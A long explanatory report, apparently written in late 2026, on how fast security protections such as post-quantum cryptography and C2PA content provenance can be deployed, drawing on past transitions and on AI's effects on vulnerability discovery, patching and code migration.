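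*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use post-quantum encryption to change nothing for now, because hurried changes to keys or settings are more likely to expose data than Anthropic's new algorithm is. The review group recommends continuing the migration, since a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort than the new ones. Google's attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs fewer than 90 million of the most demanding basic operations, or about 2²⁶, compared with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for Anthropic's attack on ML-KEM.

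NIST remained confident in the standards, but Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Such doubts can delay a migration even if nobody has broken the standards, because a manager who hears that the replacement may be flawed has a reason to put off buying it. If a later result broke ML-KEM, organisations that had finished their migration would have to begin another, and those that had made the method easy to replace would finish much sooner.

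The review group therefore wants NIST and other bodies to prioritise standardising more methods with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient. If a new competition opened in 2027 and took eight years, as the first did, it would finish in 2035. Until then, NIST's only alternatives to lattices would be HQC, SLH-DSA and any suitable designs from its current signature competition.

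### Undisclosed weaknesses in methods now in use

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a warning about the old cryptography. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

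Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call in a joint statement. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also supported the call. The British agency, the NCSC, asked for urgent action but referred organisations to its existing timeline, which runs to 2035.

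On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic methods while testing unreleased models. Anthropic says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair the affected methods. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping secret how and when they found the weaknesses.

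Because of this secrecy, the evidence is much better for the lattice attack than for the other findings. Anyone can read the lattice papers, and independent cryptographers have estimated the resources the attack would need. For the other findings, the public has only the word of the companies and agencies, none of which has named the affected methods.

The companies' later actions are better evidence than their statements, because acting costs them money. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years. On 4 December Google and Mozilla announced that they were dropping a widely used elliptic-curve standard, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

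Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains that Chrome plans to start rejecting a public website's certificate on 15 March 2027 if any authority in the chain above it uses a key on the elliptic curve P-256. About one in four unexpired certificates depends on such a key, though nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. The authorities can switch to RSA or to longer elliptic-curve keys on P-384, which hints that Google is worried about P-256 in particular.

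A large quantum computer would also break RSA and P-384, so this change cannot be meant as protection against one. Google seems to have in mind a different kind of attack, one that P-256 is more vulnerable to. Websites may also keep their own P-256 keys for now. That would make sense if breaking a single key were very expensive, because an attacker would then choose an authority's key, which can sign certificates for any website. The NSA's guidance is consistent with this. The NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods, although it does not say that any of the methods it wants removed are broken.

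VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. If that is right, the arrival date now also depends on when someone with a strong AI model and a large data centre decides to try, not only on when someone builds a new kind of machine.

### What a second route does to the date

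The expert surveys asked when a quantum computer would be able to break current cryptography. People who plan a migration need to know when *anything* will be able to, and that date is the earliest of several. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a serious mathematical attack within ten years is 10%, and that it is independent of progress in quantum computing. With the surveys' range of 28–49%, the chance that at least one of the two arrives is:

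low end: 1 − 0.72 × 0.90 = 35%

high end: 1 − 0.51 × 0.90 = 54%

Every further route adds to the total, including routes nobody has thought of. A date estimated from the known threat alone is therefore likely to be too late, even if the experts are right about that threat.

The two routes also give different amounts of warning. A code-breaking quantum computer has to be built, and engineers usually report their progress toward larger and more reliable machines. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers needs no new equipment, so whoever finds it can use it at once. An intelligence agency that found one would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

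The same replacement happens to protect against both threats, because post-quantum methods rely on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. Browser and server companies that started early because of quantum computers had protected key establishment for most web users before they heard of the new weaknesses. Work on replacing signatures had not started as early, and a practical attack on P-256 would affect signatures immediately.

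### Whether the warnings were overdone

In the last week of November, rumours spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a 55-year-old question whose answer could undermine much of cryptography. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the announcements that followed left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell steeply in price.

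Some coverage went further than the agencies had. The NSA's words do not support the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, and the article itself notes that no company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

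Anthropic's lattice announcement also drew a backlash. Critics pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away and that the results did not affect RSA. Both points are fair replies to the lattice papers, which do not concern RSA. They do not rebut the warning of 2 December, which was based on different discoveries that the critics could not examine.

The agencies' two messages that day can both be true, although they sound contradictory. An organisation whose migration takes ten years may have to hurry long before there is any immediate danger. The agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by explaining this and by stating whether their warning was related to the papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. Matishak and Martin could not tell on the day, and the companies did not settle the question until 5 December.

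The lattice papers raised a distant doubt about the new methods, while the agencies warned of a nearer problem with the old ones. Confusing the two announcements could do harm, because someone might keep using the old methods until the experts had made up their minds, which is the opposite of what the NSA and the review group recommend. Adkins (2026), in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*, tried to present the advice as nothing new, noting that Google had argued for the change since 2015.

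### The pause in research

The US government has also tried to keep the threat from arriving sooner. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and demanding to see any important finding first.

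The case for a pause is that every new attack is dangerous until people replace the method it breaks, and that others could steal it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials especially feared theft by China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide who sees such work.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the policy to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By then, Anthropic had lost nearly two months. Even if the pause holds, it stops the researchers who would tell defenders which methods to replace first. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended such testing, arguing that early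 discovery gives defenders time to act.

How long a pause can delay an attack depends on how far ahead the paused companies are. If rivals are three months behind, the delay might be about three months, whereas the shortest deadline in the executive order is four years away. A delay that short would help with changes as quick as Chrome's rejection of P-256, which takes a little over three months from announcement to enforcement. It would do very little for the federal systems that will still be using the old signatures in 2031.

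## What set the pace, and which stages AI can shorten

Delaying an attack by three months helps little when a protection takes years to deploy, so the more important question is how much faster deployment could be. That depends on which stages took the most time in earlier transitions.

| | Year 2000 repair | IPv6 | HTTPS | Post-quantum key establishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a standard | Most repairs needed none | About 5 years (1990–1995) | Netscape designed it alone, around 1994 | 8 years (2016–2024) |
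| Waiting for large-scale action | 16 years (1979–1995) | 16 years (1995–2012) | About 21 years (1994–2015) | None: Cloudflare switched it on in 2022 |
| From there to majority coverage | Under 5 years, for the most important US federal systems | 14 years, for Google's users | About 2 years, for Chrome page loads | 3 years, for human traffic at Cloudflare |
| Slow last users | Minor systems and small firms, into 2000 | Half of users remain | 95–99% by about 2020, little change since | 27% of that traffic remains |
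| Who had to act | Every owner of software with two-digit years | Network operators, websites, device makers | Website owners and their advertising suppliers | Makers of browsers and server software |
| Who could act for others | Software makers | Mobile operators, large delivery companies | Hosting companies, Let's Encrypt, browser makers | A few browser makers, and companies such as Cloudflare |
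| What forced action | The calendar | Very little, since address sharing eased the shortage | Browser warnings and limits on HTTP pages | Fear of stored traffic |

For the date repair, IPv6 and HTTPS, the longest stage was the wait between having a remedy and first applying it on a large scale. Post-quantum key establishment had no such wait, because Google and Cloudflare tested candidate algorithms while NIST was still choosing among them.

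### Fitting a growth curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to adopt them. The logistic curve describes this S shape with two numbers, a growth rate *k* and the date *m* at which coverage reaches half:

coverage at time *t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the share that has the technology divided by the share that doesn't. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same percentage every year, so two measurements are enough to find *k*:

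*k* = (ln of the later odds − ln of the earlier odds) / years between them

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 10% to 90% coverage multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9. Since ln 81 is 4.39, this takes 4.39/*k* years.

The share of Google's users on IPv6 took 11.3 years to rise from 5% on 2 December 2014 (York) to 50.1% on 28 March 2026 (Ford).

earlier odds: 5/95 = 0.053, and ln 0.053 = −2.94

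later odds: 50.1/49.9 = 1.004, and ln 1.004 = 0.004

*k* = (0.004 + 2.94) / 11.3 = 0.26 a year

10% to 90%: 4.39 / 0.26 = about 17 years

The same calculation gives much shorter times for the other cases.

| Case | Two points | Growth rate *k* a year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repair, mission-critical federal systems | 21% in May 1997, 99.9% in December 1999 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
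| IPv6, Google's users | 5% in December 2014, 50.1% in March 2026 | 0.26 | 17 |
| HTTPS, Chrome page loads | 30–45% in 2015, 95–99% around 2020 | 0.6–1.1 | 4–7 |
| Post-quantum key establishment, human traffic at Cloudflare | 1.8% in early 2024, 50% in October 2025 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The HTTPS result is a range because the shares differed between operating systems. The Year 2000 result is sensitive to the final figure, and would rise from 1.4 years to 1.9 if that figure were 99% instead of 99.9%. None of these times is a deployment lead time, because they leave out the time spent developing the standard, waiting for adoption to begin and reaching the last users. HTTPS took 4 to 7 years on this measure, but about 26 years counting from Netscape's start.

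### Why two points describe and do not predict

The curve has two unknowns, so it can fit any two rising points exactly, whether or not the technology follows it. Testing it requires a third measurement, and the third measurements fit badly.

The IPv6, post-quantum and HTTPS curves all overestimate adoption. York noted in December 2014 that IPv6 had been below 1% two years earlier. A curve through 1% at that earlier date and 5% in December 2014 has a growth rate of 0.83 and reaches half of users in mid-2018, almost eight years too early. The post-quantum curve reaches about 92% in December 2026, but the actual figure was 73%. Even the slowest HTTPS curve reaches 99.8% in 2025, while Thompson and colleagues put Chrome on Windows at 95% that year.

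The 17-year IPv6 curve also overstates the most recent growth. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, where this one rises by about 6.5 percentage points a year, or about five in nine months. Ford records a share of 49.56% on 21 June 2025, and the share rose by only about half a point in the following nine months.

All these curves are too high at the end, probably because the users who are easiest to upgrade come first, while a logistic curve treats the remaining users as equally easy to upgrade. But extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. In 2014, after twenty years, HTTPS accounted for under 30% of Firefox page loads, and there was no reason to expect near-complete coverage by 2020. Growth sped up because Let's Encrypt and the browser makers made HTTPS easier to adopt and harder to refuse.

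### Testing the explanations

The number of people who must each make a decision explains slow deployment better than the number of parties involved. Hundreds of millions of websites could move to HTTPS within a few years, while tens of thousands of networks have spent decades on IPv6. Cloudflare's figures for post-quantum key establishment allow a clean comparison, because they cover the same technology on the same date. By October 2025, a few browser makers had brought it to half of the human traffic at Cloudflare, while the many separate owners of its customers' servers had reached only 3.7%.

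That comparison also suggests that gatekeepers matter, though having them is not enough. Browser makers could have discouraged HTTP as early as the 1990s, but they hardly did so until certificates were free and HTTPS was common.

The benefit to the first adopter also has to exceed the cost. A website that switched to HTTPS in 1996 protected its visitors immediately, but few owners did so, and adoption took off only when the cost fell. The mobile operator Reliance Jio adopted IPv6 quickly because, as a newcomer, it could save money by doing so.

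IPv6 differs more clearly from the rest in its compatibility with older systems. A browser with post-quantum key establishment can still connect to a server without it, but a device with only IPv6 needs a translation service to reach one with only IPv4. Small faults can also cause long delays. Cloudflare scanned its customers' servers and found that the faster way of offering post-quantum key establishment would break 0.05% of connections. It judged this too many and chose a slower way that every server accepted.

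The fast transitions needed little new hardware, which fits the idea that equipment sets the pace. However, they also had strong gatekeepers, so the four cases cannot show how much each factor contributed to the speed. The US government provides a better comparison for the effect of deadlines. Its agencies finished almost all their critical Year 2000 repairs in time but mostly missed the IPv6 deadlines, which carried no penalty.

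### Three more cases

Reference-class estimation means estimating how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, and ignoring its own plan. This corrects for planners' optimism, such as that of the IPv6 engineers who could not imagine a transition of more than five years. But the estimate depends on which projects count as similar. The average time from 10% to 90% deployment is about six years across the four cases and three years without IPv6.

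People also remember transitions that were slow or troublesome, and IPv6 is famous largely for being late, so a set of famous cases makes deployment look slower than it usually is. Leaving out transitions that never finish, because they have no completion time, creates the opposite bias and makes the average too short. Three further cases help to check for both biases.

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published it in August 2018 after about four years of work. Chrome and Firefox switched on the final version that October, and roughly half of popular websites supported it within four years. Early adopters benefited immediately because it opens connections faster than its predecessor. Both ends of a connection can also fall back to the older version. But some network equipment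 dropped the new messages during early trials, so engineers had to disguise them as messages of the old version.

DNSSEC has stalled mainly at signing, which domain owners have to arrange. Internet providers, by contrast, have turned on signature checking for many users at once. Owners gain little from signing while few resolvers check signatures, and a mistake can make their domain unreachable.

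Telephone companies use STIR/SHAKEN to sign the caller's number, so that the company receiving the call can detect a fake one. Engineers published its core standards in 2018. The US Congress passed a law requiring it in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission made large carriers install it in the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Smaller carriers got one or two more years. The law thus brought the system into large carriers' networks about three years after the standards were published, which might never have happened voluntarily. But a signature is lost when a call crosses an older part of the telephone network, which the deadline did not cover, so many calls still arrive without one. Signatures also don't stop fraudsters from calling from numbers they are entitled to use.

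| Case | Could gatekeepers switch on most of it? | Did the first adopter gain at once? | Did it work with old systems? | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repair | No | Yes | Often only through bridges | Fast once begun |
| IPv6 | In some countries | Rarely | Only with translation | Slow |
| HTTPS before 2015 | Hardly | Yes, at a high cost | Yes | Slow |
| HTTPS from 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast |
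| Post-quantum key establishment | Yes, except on customers' servers | Yes | Yes, after repairs | Fast |
| TLS 1.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after repairs | Fast |
| DNSSEC | Only the checking | Rarely | Yes | Stalled |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Yes, at large carriers | Rarely | Not across older networks | Fast installation, partial coverage |

Every case with "yes" in all three columns was fast. The Year 2000 repair and STIR/SHAKEN each lacked at least one of these advantages, and in both cases an enforced deadline partly made up for it. The pattern is weak evidence about causes because there are only a handful of cases, and some share the same browser makers. Still, cases that resemble a new protection on these points are a better guide to its lead time than the average, though the range of likely results remains wide.

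### How much time AI saves in rewriting code

Much of the Year 2000 repair was finding and changing the same kind of code in many places. AI models are now good at this. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for the code that needs changing and uses a language model to help edit it. Over twelve months, three Google developers used it for 39 migrations, meaning internal changes to existing software. They submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 individual edits, and the model wrote 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand.

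That estimate comes from the people who used the tool, and nobody did the same migrations by hand for comparison. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes similar work in other parts of the company and counts a migration as a success if AI saves at least half the total time. Google calculated the savings for finished migrations mostly from historical data, and for some unfinished ones it extrapolated from engineers' estimates on a sample of changes. People reviewed the model's code the same way as other code and added missing tests.

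Models have improved a lot since then, so the saving is probably larger now. But rewriting code is only part of a repair. Testing took 50 to 70% of the time in Year 2000 projects, so if AI had done everything else instantly, those projects would still have taken at least half as long. AI can write and run tests too, but testing whether two organisations' systems work together requires both organisations to take part. Google also had an unusual advantage, because it owned all the code and could decide to change it.

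### Whether repairs keep up with AI-found flaws

Software security in 2026 provided a large practical test of which steps AI speeds up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that the number of software flaws disclosed worldwide that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025.

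Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
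| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers were patching faster, but the backlog tripled because they received about 650 reports a month and issued about 100 patches. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models had produced. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, against 11,813 new findings. Its total of 217 fixes comes from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's summary for the same date gives 629. VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so the lower figure may be out of date. VulnCheck's stronger objection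 is that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rated another six as low severity. Some of the backlog therefore needs no patch. Anthropic reports that 94% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that review.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports a similar finding from the telecoms company Verizon, and says repair times are rising. Organisations have most reason to fix these flaws, so ordinary ones probably take longer.

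Patching faster takes more staff and may cause outages. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, according to Hendrix and Faler. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts told the paper that rushed patches were probably behind some of that month's large outages, because patches change core systems. AI-written patches also need checking. Half of those tested in one study didn't work, according to *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with a co-author of the study.

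Repairs go much faster where one organisation owns the systems. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is almost thirty times the number of known patches in outside projects. The comparison is rough because the article omits how many issues Anthropic found and how serious they were, but it is consistent with the difference between browsers and customers' servers.

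Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 maintainers would get 30 days instead of 90 before the company discloses a serious flaw. The stated reasons are that models can now help write the fix and that someone else's model may soon find the same flaw. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. If organisations keep taking 87 days to install patches, more than half will still be vulnerable when those details are published. The policy makes exceptions for software that is hard to deploy, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a standard.

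### Standards, certification, procurement and hardware

Those exceptions match the deployment stages that AI has done least to shorten. Standards are slow partly for technical reasons, and AI can help with these, for instance by searching for attacks on a new cryptographic method. But engineers also spend years bargaining. Cloudflare describes how a dispute over how to store private keys delayed ML-DSA. Almost everyone agreed that a 32-byte seed was technically best, but some suppliers had already made keys without keeping the seed, so the standards group allowed the seed, the longer key, or both. In a related standard for hybrid signatures, engineers thought 26 variants were too many and cut the number to 18 in a year. They then added a short list of recommended variants, which grew from three to six. A model could have written any of these formats in minutes, but that would not have made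 the suppliers give up their existing keys.

Certification depends on the capacity of a few bodies and on others' trust in them. Cloudflare expected audits of the hardware that holds signing keys to be a bottleneck, because many manufacturers would submit products at once after NIST published its standards. AI could help manufacturers prepare their evidence and help auditors read it. But it might also increase the number of submissions, as it did with reports of software flaws, and auditors would still have to take responsibility for the result.

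Procurement follows yearly budgets and existing contracts. Replacing hardware takes even longer, because owners usually keep it until it wears out. AI may help engineers design a replacement sooner, but a utility that bought equipment expected to last fifteen years would still have to pay to replace it early.

Even if AI greatly speeds up one stage, the total time may fall only slightly. Suppose a protection takes ten years to deploy: two for the standard, two for writing and testing the software, one for certification, and five for purchasing and installation. If AI makes the software stage four times as fast, the total falls to eight and a half years. If the same progress in AI also brings the threat forward by three years, a protection that would have been ready just in time will be a year and a half late.

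In 2026, Cloudflare brought its deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography forward by two years, citing AI-accelerated research. AI had therefore made the work more urgent, whether or not it had also made it faster. Cloudflare doesn't control its suppliers' systems, but GeekRadar reports that it will require critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography, which gives them a reason to act sooner than they had planned.

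## Content provenance: standards since 2021, little coverage in 2026

*Content provenance* is machine-readable evidence of where a picture, recording or text came from and how it changed. It is harder to spread than better encryption, which a browser maker can give to millions of people with one update. Provenance evidence has to pass intact through a camera, an editing program, a publisher and a social network, which usually belong to different companies. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and three other organisations founded in February 2021. In a November 2026 survey, about one news image in 185 carried a signed C2PA record, which users know as Content Credentials.

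### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that the camera computes a *hash* of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The camera adds statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model, then signs the hash and the statements together. A certificate, much like a website's, authenticates the signing key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the picture since the camera signed it.

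The photographer then crops the picture, which changes the hash. An editing program that supports C2PA writes and signs a second record that lists the edit and refers to the first. A program without C2PA support may delete the record or leave it attached to a picture it no longer matches.

The data can next be lost when a newspaper publishes the picture. The newspaper's software, or the delivery company that serves its files, makes smaller copies and often strips out everything except the image itself. The press standards body IPTC runs a monthly survey called Metawatch. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), 89.3% of news images had no embedded data of any kind in September 2026, compared with 80% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. The IPTC often can't tell from the published image alone whether a delivery company removed the data or the publisher never included it.

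Newspapers can keep the credits embedded in their images. IMATAG found credits in none of *USA Today*'s images in 2019, and the IPTC found them in 95% in 2026. But over four monthly surveys, nine publishers started to keep some embedded data and eighteen stopped.

Finally, a reader shares the picture on a social network, which compresses it again. The network has to read the record before compressing the picture, and then show the result in a way people understand. If it skips either step, viewers learn nothing about the picture's origin.

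### Recovering a lost record

When a picture loses its record, someone may still hold a copy. Guidance from the NSA (2025) and partner agencies describes "Durable Content Credentials", which add two ways to find that copy, a watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark is a pattern in the pixels too faint for people to see, and it can hold a number that software looks up in a database. The fingerprint is a code computed from the picture's general appearance. Unlike a hash, it stays almost the same when someone shrinks the picture, so software can search stored fingerprints for the closest match.

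Watermarks and fingerprints work only if somebody stored the record and keeps the database available. A fingerprint can also lead to the wrong record, for example when two photographers stood side by side or when a forger changed one small but important detail. A determined forger can damage a watermark, or copy one onto a real photograph to make it look AI-generated.

Some watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, simply mark pictures that AI has generated or edited so that a detector can recognise them later. But people need access to the detector. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

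### Five years of rollout

The table's dates for the coalition come mainly from C2PA's announcements. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* gives the date for Sony's and Fujifilm's cameras, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* covers Google's phone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Six organisations found C2PA |
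| January 2022 | First specification |
| 2024 | Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon join the steering committee. Sony and Fujifilm add support to cameras |
| June 2025 | The conformance programme opens |
| Later in 2025 | Google's Pixel 10 phone and Nikon's Z6III camera support C2PA |
| February 2026 | Version 2.3 of the specification |
| July 2026 | TikTok joins the steering committee |
| September 2026 | Apple announces a system of its own |

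The coalition wrote its first specification in eleven months, far less time than NIST needed for post-quantum cryptography. Getting companies to use it has taken much longer. Camera makers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for news publishers to adopt C2PA, while the publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it, the same kind of deadlock that IPv6 faced.

The conformance programme tests whether products follow the specification and meet security requirements, and it manages a list of trusted signers, according to slides by Quinn (2025), the IPTC's managing director. The specification has kept changing, and by April 2026 a workshop document from the library federation DLF (2026) linked to version 2.4.

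Many products cover only a small part of what people photograph. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added a provenance record only to pictures edited with AI. Canon (2026) launched its system for news organisations in May, for two camera models and at first only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who need a paid licence (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).

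Apple's entry could matter more because it sells so many phones. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the camera sensor itself can sign the raw image before any software touches it. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the phone keeps this signed data like a film negative. If the owner chooses to "develop" it, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the picture. The owner can then compare this picture with the edited version.

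But people have to switch to a special camera mode first. At launch, Apple (2026) did not offer the mode in China or allow people in the EU to take such pictures. The design also moves away from C2PA, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Publishers and social networks may therefore have to support two systems.

### Measured coverage

Each month Metawatch takes up to 20 recent articles from each news site and checks the main picture in each. On 1 July 2026 it found C2PA records in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). On 1 November, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) put the share at 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 images, from 477 sites in 122 countries. The increase is about 25 images, which is too few to support a forecast.

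Very few of these records involved news photography. In July, OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, the IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. The IPTC's own website supplied four of the 15. None of the signers was a camera maker, although a picture signed by a camera and then edited in Adobe's software might be listed under Adobe. Two records failed the check, one because the file had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired.

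The share across all news images is probably even lower, because an article's main picture often comes from a news agency and is more likely than the others to keep its embedded data. Some sites may also send the IPTC's software different files from the ones readers receive.

Social networks do better at labelling AI-generated content, though this is an easier task. In 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five networks, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

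| Network | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every network except Instagram had improved since the first test. Many of the remaining failures came from mismatched formats. According to IPTC (2026), Instagram apparently read only the older kind of label, which Meta's generator used, while LinkedIn read only C2PA records. Pinterest read both kinds but missed Google's C2PA records, which were more complex than OpenAI's. The IPTC recommends that every generator use both kinds of label.

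The test used well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output, so we can infer little from it about fakes made by people who want to deceive. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, but this total is also hard to interpret because it combines Content Credentials with watermarks and labels that users added themselves.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

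Nikon joined C2PA in 2021 and added signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could be made to sign false images as genuine. Nikon suspended the signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

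That did not immediately stop people from trusting the false images. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon switched off its own checking service but that other checking websites still accepted the images. Revocation works only when every checker looks for it. It also harms honest photographers, because a checker that cannot distinguish the false signatures from the real ones has to treat both as untrusted.

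A web browser maker can reject a bad certificate authority for all its users at once. Many separate parties check provenance, so removing a faulty signer may take longer than adding it did. Apple can act more narrowly by revoking the images from a single sensor if their raw data stop looking like that sensor's normal output.

Besides the fault in one Nikon product, there are doubts about the standard itself. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found C2PA promising but advised against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. In *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, Microsoft is more positive about records that a device creates and signs in a high-security environment, saying they allow high-confidence checks.

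### Legal deadlines

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 942, as amended in 2025 by AB 853, now require some of the companies involved to act.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of new AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way. Those who publish deepfakes must label them |
| 2 August 2026 | California: large AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio, and offer a free detector |
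| 2 December 2026 | EU: the marking duty extends to AI systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large online platforms must look for provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly remove it |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must embed provenance data by default |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) created the four-month delay for older systems. The delay applies only to machine-readable marking, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The EU's other transparency duties began in August. A voluntary code from the European Commission suggests how companies can comply.

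Article 50 does not require camera makers to sign photographs, and it allows marks that ordinary people cannot see. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can comply fully while someone who receives an AI-generated picture in a group chat learns nothing about its origin.

California's law covers more of the photograph's journey because it also applies to the phone and the social network. But the device rule, which starts in 2028, covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from then on, so older phones can stay in use without complying. It also applies only as far as compliance is technically feasible. American telephone companies had a similar problem with caller signatures. Large carriers installed them by the legal deadline, but calls still lost their signatures in older parts of the network.

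### The case for provenance and the objections

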